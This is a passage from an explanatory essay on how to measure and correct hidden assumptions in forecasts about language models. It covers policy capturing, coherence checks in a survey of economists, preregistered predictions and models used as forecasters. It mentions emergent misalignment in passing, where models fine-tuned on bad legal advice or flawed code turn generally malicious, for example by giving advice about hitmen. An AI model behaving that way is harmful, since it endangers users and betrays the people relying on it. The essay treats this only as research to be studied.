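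Conflicts between what people say about a chatbot and how they treat it are probably more often about memory and sincerity than about consciousness. If a man says a chatbot is just a text generator but trusts its promise to keep a secret, he is assuming it can keep promises. If he asks why it gave a wrong answer and believes its explanation, he is assuming it can accurately report how it works. Both assumptions are about what the software can do, so he could find out they were wrong without settling whether it has a mind.

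## How hidden assumptions can be measured and corrected

Few of the studies described so far asked the same people both what they think of language models and what they expect the models to do. Psychologists have made this kind of comparison with doctors and other experts for decades, and their main method would work on AI researchers with little change.

### Policy capturing

The method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*. People often have to use *cues* they can observe to judge something they can't observe directly. In an example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, physicians looked at tissue slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would survive. A researcher can measure how closely each cue is related to the outcome (its *ecological validity*) and to the judge's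 estimates (*cue utilization*), and how closely the estimates match the outcome (*achievement*).

*Policy capturing*, also called judgment analysis, estimates how much each cue influences the judge. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) trace it to a 1955 article by Hammond and describe it as a way to find the consistent policy behind a person's inconsistent judgments. The researcher writes scenarios in which the cues vary, collects a judgment on each, and fits an equation such as

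*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *X*₁ + *b*₂ × *X*₂ + *e*,

where *Y* is the judgment, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the cues, and *e* is whatever the cues don't explain. The weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ can then be compared with the weights the person reports.

In an invented example, an expert says that realistic trials, in which people use a model for actual work, are the most important evidence of how useful it will be. A researcher describes four models to her and asks how likely a company is to still be using each one after a year.

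| Benchmark score | Realistic trial | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High | Success | 0.70 |
| High | Failure | 0.60 |
| Low | Success | 0.30 |
| Low | Failure | 0.20 |

A high benchmark score raises her forecast by 0.40, and a successful trial raises it by only 0.10, regardless of the other result. The benchmark therefore has four times as much influence as the trial, although she said that trials matter most.

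She might still have a good defense. A weight depends on how far apart the researcher set the two values of a cue. If "high" and "low" meant scores of 95 and 5 percent, while the successful trial was only slightly better than the failed one, the benchmark should change her forecast more. Or she may have been thinking of today's leading models, which all score high, so only a trial can distinguish them. The researcher can avoid both problems by giving exact values and asking for her view in the same units: "How much would your forecast change if this trial had failed?"

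Four forecasts are also too few to separate a policy from carelessness. A real study would use more cues and repeat some scenarios. If the researcher also knows the true outcomes, the *lens model equation* can help to explain why a judge does badly:

achievement = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

*R*ₑ is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome, *R*ₛ is how well another weighted sum of the cues can predict the person's judgments, and *G* is how closely the two sums agree. *C* covers any knowledge that the sums miss. Suppose *C* is zero, *R*ₑ is 0.8 and *R*ₛ is 0.9. A forecaster with ideal weights (*G* = 1) has an achievement of 0.72, and one with a *G* of 0.5 has 0.36. The second forecaster needs to change an assumption. Someone with ideal weights but a low *R*ₛ has the right assumptions but applies them inconsistently, so new information about models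 wouldn't help much.

Nobody appears to have done a full policy-capturing study of beliefs about language models. Vafa and colleagues came closest when they trained BERT to predict which answers would change people's confidence in a model. But they pooled their respondents and didn't ask them to rate what had influenced them, so there were no reported weights to compare.

### How well experts know their own weights

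British family doctors are among the most closely studied experts. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) fitted a separate equation to each doctor's prescribing decisions and estimates of heart disease risk, and found that doctors could take only limited information into account.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports two further studies. In one, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognizing the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had inferred from their decisions. In the other, the researchers recorded which information 30 doctors chose to look at. The doctors' ratings of what had influenced them corresponded to what they had looked at, but not to what had affected their decisions. They may have known what they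 paid attention to and assumed it had influenced them.

The expert in the invented example could have made the same mistake. If she spent an hour reading about a trial and two seconds on a benchmark score, she would remember the trial, even if the score had determined her forecast.

However, a mismatch between reported and fitted weights doesn't prove that someone lacks self-knowledge. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare two reconstructions of a person's policy, a statistical one and the person's own description, and either could be wrong. The statistical one will be wrong if it assumes that people add up the cues when they don't. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, found that when two stockbrokers rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors, the effect of one factor often depended on another for both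 of them. An AI researcher might similarly ignore a trial unless the model had already done well on benchmarks.

The older studies probably underestimated people for this reason. According to Morris and colleagues, research in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but only 40 percent of their own participants did so. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. When Morris and colleagues allowed for shortcuts, people's reported weights matched their choices much better than in most earlier work. (Reporting a single attribute is easy, but the average correlations for choices of home were still 0.75 and 0.82 without the people who used only one.)

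People are less familiar with forecasting what a language model will do than with choosing a home or a movie. It would also be hard to select forecasters who know themselves well, because none of the measures Morris and colleagues tried, including questionnaires about introspection, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

### Coherence checks in a survey of economists

Policy capturing requires many similar judgments from each person, while a coherence check needs only a few probabilities or estimates that should be consistent with one another. Researchers have already used coherence checks on forecasts about AI.

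*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave the probability that each scenario would be the one an expert panel chose most often. These answers were probabilities, whereas LEAP's panelists had predicted shares of a vote. But participants also saw the LEAP experts' average answers, which may have anchored their own.

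Besides making sure that the scenario probabilities added up to 100 percent, the researchers checked for seven possible problems:

- The overall forecast is very far from the average of the three scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall forecast is outside the range of the three scenario forecasts.
- The forecast for moderate progress isn't between the other two.
- AI progress has the opposite effect to the one that more than 85 percent of participants expect.
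- The effect changes direction between 2030 and 2050.
- A number is implausible, such as annual growth above 30 percent.
- The unemployment rate and the shares of three types of job add up to more than 100 percent.

Several of these are not errors of logic, since someone can coherently think that moderate progress would create jobs and rapid progress would destroy them. The check against the majority could even pressure people with unusual but well-founded views to change their answers. Karger and colleagues therefore emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers had been flagged, explained the problem, and told them to keep any forecasts that reflected their true beliefs. Those who reported spending substantial time on this could receive another $50. The researchers didn't contact members of the public.

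In the end they excluded forecasts for only one reason, an overall forecast outside the range of the person's own three scenarios. If growth will be 2 percent with slow progress, 3 percent with moderate and 4 percent with rapid, and one of these must happen, an overall forecast of 5 percent makes no sense. The account of the checks doesn't give the number of people who failed at first, but the sample sizes before and after show how many dropped out of the main results:

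| | Started | Left for economic growth | Left for labor force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

On growth, the three expert groups lost 13 of 159 people (8 percent) and the public lost 140 of 401 (35 percent). Only the experts had a chance to correct their answers, so the difference doesn't mean that they are four times as coherent as the public.

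The process changed the medians very little. The economists' overall forecast for growth in 2030 stayed at 2.5 percent. Their forecast for rapid progress fell from 3.5 to 3.3 percent, and the AI experts' fell from 4 to 3.7. The largest changes in the growth forecasts were for 2050 with rapid progress, where the superforecasters' median fell from 4.5 to 4 percent and the public's from 5 to 4.5. Incoherent answers therefore don't explain the main results, but individuals could have changed their answers in opposite directions without moving the medians much.

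The checks also miss a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives the three scenarios probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, expects growth of 2, 3 and 8 percent in them, and forecasts 2.5 percent overall. The weighted average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.2 percent, which is 1.7 points above the overall forecast. The first check would flag only a gap of more than five times the forecast, or 12.5 points.

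Some tolerance is necessary because participants gave medians, which can't be averaged this way. If the man is fairly sure of the growth rate within each scenario, he sees a 30 percent chance of about 2 percent growth and a 30 percent chance of about 8 percent, so his overall median should be about 3 percent, and his answer of 2.5 is only slightly too low. But a check with a tolerance of 12.5 points will catch little except typing errors.

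None of the seven checks compares a numerical forecast with a general opinion, though the survey collected both. Participants also chose the statement closest to their view of AI's effect on growth by 2050, and one option was that AI will boost growth more than any previous technological revolution. If someone chose that option and then forecast growth of 2.5 percent in 2050, the two answers would seem to conflict. They might expect aging or bad policy to cancel most of the boost, or they might not have connected the two answers. Researchers could compare these answers to look for gaps between participants' stated views and working assumptions, without surveying anyone again.

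### Predictions written beside a theory

A *preregistered* prediction, which a person records with a date before anyone knows the outcome, guards against hindsight bias. The record should also include the person's theory, how confident they are in it and what it implies if researchers want to test whether the predictions follow from the theory.

Suppose a researcher is 90 percent confident that chatbots are simulated characters. She writes that, if so, training a model to give bad legal advice has an 80 percent chance of making it malicious in general. Let *u* be the chance of that result if her theory is false. Her own forecast should be

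0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × *u*.

Since *u* must be between 0 and 1, the forecast must be between 72 and 82 percent. If she writes 30 percent, she is either less confident in the theory than she said or isn't using it to make predictions. Researchers can check this before the experiment starts. The range would be much wider if she were only 50 percent confident in the theory, so the method works best on people with strong opinions.

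The record also has to define what result would count as a success. The dispute over emergent misalignment showed that the rate of misaligned answers can be 20 percent on one list of questions and 3 percent on another. A researcher who predicts only that the model "will become misaligned" could claim success in either case, so she should name the model, the questions and the rate that would count. She should also publish all her predictions, because someone who records fifty and mentions only the best three will seem more accurate than she is.

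Morris and colleagues show what recorded predictions can reveal. They described their experiment to decision scientists and excluded 23 who had already heard of the task. Only three of the remaining 147 predicted a correlation as high as 0.80 between reported and fitted weights, and none predicted a higher one. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average. But the group was almost exactly right about how many people could identify the rule they had used, predicting 36 percent when the results were 35 and 36 percent. Without a record of these predictions, the experts might have remembered both results as obvious, or critics might have said they were wrong about introspection in general.

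The study didn't ask the decision scientists for their theories, so it can't show which assumption misled them about the weights. Research on language models has the same limitation, since none of the studies described here connects each person's prediction to a theory they wrote down first.

### What helps people correct an assumption

One remedy is to score people's forecasts and show them the results. Scores help identify good forecasters. Karger and colleagues note that earlier research found superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of tournaments. In advice reported by the University of Cambridge, Sutherland and Burgman say that qualifications and experience don't distinguish good experts from poor ones, so the only way to tell is to test them.

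A formal version of this idea gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. In an invented example from a TU Delft course, three experts forecast Dutch eating habits and receive weights of 0.009, 0.417 and 0.574, based on how well calibrated and informative their ranges were. This method could improve a survey's combined forecast without changing any expert's views, but it requires test questions that resemble the real one. Someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not be good at predicting when AI will do all human work.

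There is less evidence that scores correct people's assumptions about AI. After learning the results of the novice laboratory trial, biosecurity forecasters lowered their estimates, though by less than their earlier answers implied. Players of Carlini's game learn whether they were overconfident, but the published results don't show whether they did better afterwards. People also can't tell from a forecast's score which assumption behind it was wrong. It would be more useful to score the assumptions too, for example by asking the engineer from the first section what share of the problems will be variations on old ones and scoring that answer.

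People can also question their assumptions before any result is known. In a classic experiment on confidence, participants chose an answer and then listed a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only listing reasons against the answer made their confidence more realistic. A forecaster could try this with an assumption, for example by writing down one way a model might do well on a test and still be useless in a laboratory. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for forecasts about AI.

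In the survey of economists, Karger and colleagues contacted everyone in the expert groups whose forecasts were flagged as inconsistent and showed them the inconsistencies. This led to few changes in the medians. Nobody knows yet whether it made the forecasts more accurate, since the first outcomes are for 2030, and there is no comparison group because every flagged expert was contacted. People can also make their forecasts consistent by changing the wrong number. Someone who expects rapid progress to double growth, but forgot to include this in their overall forecast, could remove the inconsistency by deciding that rapid progress won't matter much.

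When experts disagree, conditional forecasts can help them find out what they disagree about. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

If B accepted A's 40 percent and changed nothing else, B's average would be 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 3.8 percent, and about two thirds of the difference would disappear, so these two should argue about how fast AI is improving. By contrast, most of the real experts' disagreement about the economy in the long run came from what they thought very capable AI would do to it, so much of that disagreement would remain even with better evidence about AI progress.

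Finding the source of a disagreement doesn't settle it, and the survey didn't have participants debate one another. Sutherland and Burgman recommend diverse groups over individual experts and warn against deferring to the most assertive person. Their advice comes from policy and ecology, and we don't yet know how well it applies to arguments about AI.

### Language models as a second opinion

A forecaster can also compare their own prediction with a language model's and look for the reasons for any difference. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how good such model predictions are. They had models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight old machine learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Half the prompts asked for an improvement and half for a change that would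 make the score worse. Five models then predicted the new score from each idea, the code and the current score. Nineteen of the 288 ideas produced no usable result, which left 269.

Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions, which accounted for about half of the variation in the actual changes (*R*² = 0.49). The *R*² was 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down for 82 percent of the ideas. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under simple statistical assumptions, always picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve about 70 percent of the gain available from the best idea.

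All five models underestimated the largest changes. When an idea had a big effect, Opus 5.5 predicted about 61 percent of it on average. Any forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate the most extreme results, because they are partly due to things nobody could have foreseen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an *R*² of 0.49 would predict only 49 percent of a large change, so underestimates alone don't show a bias towards caution.

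Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction needs the reverse slope, which is the average actual change for each point of predicted change. It equals *R*² divided by the first slope, or 0.49 ÷ 0.61 = 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 10 points, the actual gain was about 8 on average. For the other models, the reverse slope is between 0.6 and 0.75. Users should therefore shrink the models' predictions a little rather than enlarge them.

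The results vary too much between tasks to rely on a model without first checking it on similar problems. The *R*² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. There were no human forecasters to compare with, and the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues, who judged research ideas about as accurately as a coin toss, had a different task.

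A model is also unlikely to notice an assumption shared by nearly everyone who wrote its training text. These experiments were adjustments to well-understood programs, so good performance on them is weak evidence that a model would have predicted that training on flawed code leads to advice about hitmen. A safer use is to have models look for the assumptions in people's written reasons. Karger and colleagues used one model to list the main considerations behind the economists' forecasts, checked the list by hand, and used another model to count how often each consideration appeared.

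### A study of the same researchers' views and predictions

A study that combined these methods could give 200 AI researchers two tasks a week apart, in random order. In one task, they would say by how many percentage points each of four kinds of evidence should change a forecast that a new model can do a particular week-long job. The evidence could be a benchmark score, the result of a realistic trial, whether the test problems were new, and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. The researchers would see the exact values for each kind of evidence, and would also answer a few general questions, such as whether models can solve new kinds of problem.

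In the other task, the researchers would make the forecasts. Four cues with two values each give 16 combinations. Each researcher would see every combination twice, with different names and details, and give a probability each time. They would also explain one scenario in their own words, to catch misunderstandings.

The repetition is important because people forecast inconsistently. If a researcher's forecasts for the same scenario typically vary by 10 points around their average, the standard error is about 3.5 points for the estimated weight of each cue (10 × √(1/16 + 1/16)) and 5 points for the difference between two weights. So a researcher who claims to give trials 5 points more weight than benchmarks may be right even if the estimates show equal weights. With 200 researchers, this inconsistency would hardly affect the average.

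Before collecting any data, the organizers should write down what would count as evidence against a gap between researchers' stated views and their predictions. Each researcher makes two rounds of 16 forecasts, and each round provides a set of weights. If the weights that researchers report differ from one of these sets by no more than the two sets differ from each other, and the differences don't lean in one direction, their stated views match their predictions as well as can be expected. If most researchers say that trials matter more but give the benchmark more weight in their forecasts, by a margin well beyond the noise, there is a gap.

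The organizers could then show a random half of the researchers their own fitted weights and give everyone 16 new scenarios. Researchers who see their weights and start giving trials more influence probably meant what they said. Those who keep forecasting as before and withdraw their statement have a different view of models from the one they first gave. The other half would show how much people change without seeing their weights, a comparison the survey of economists lacked.
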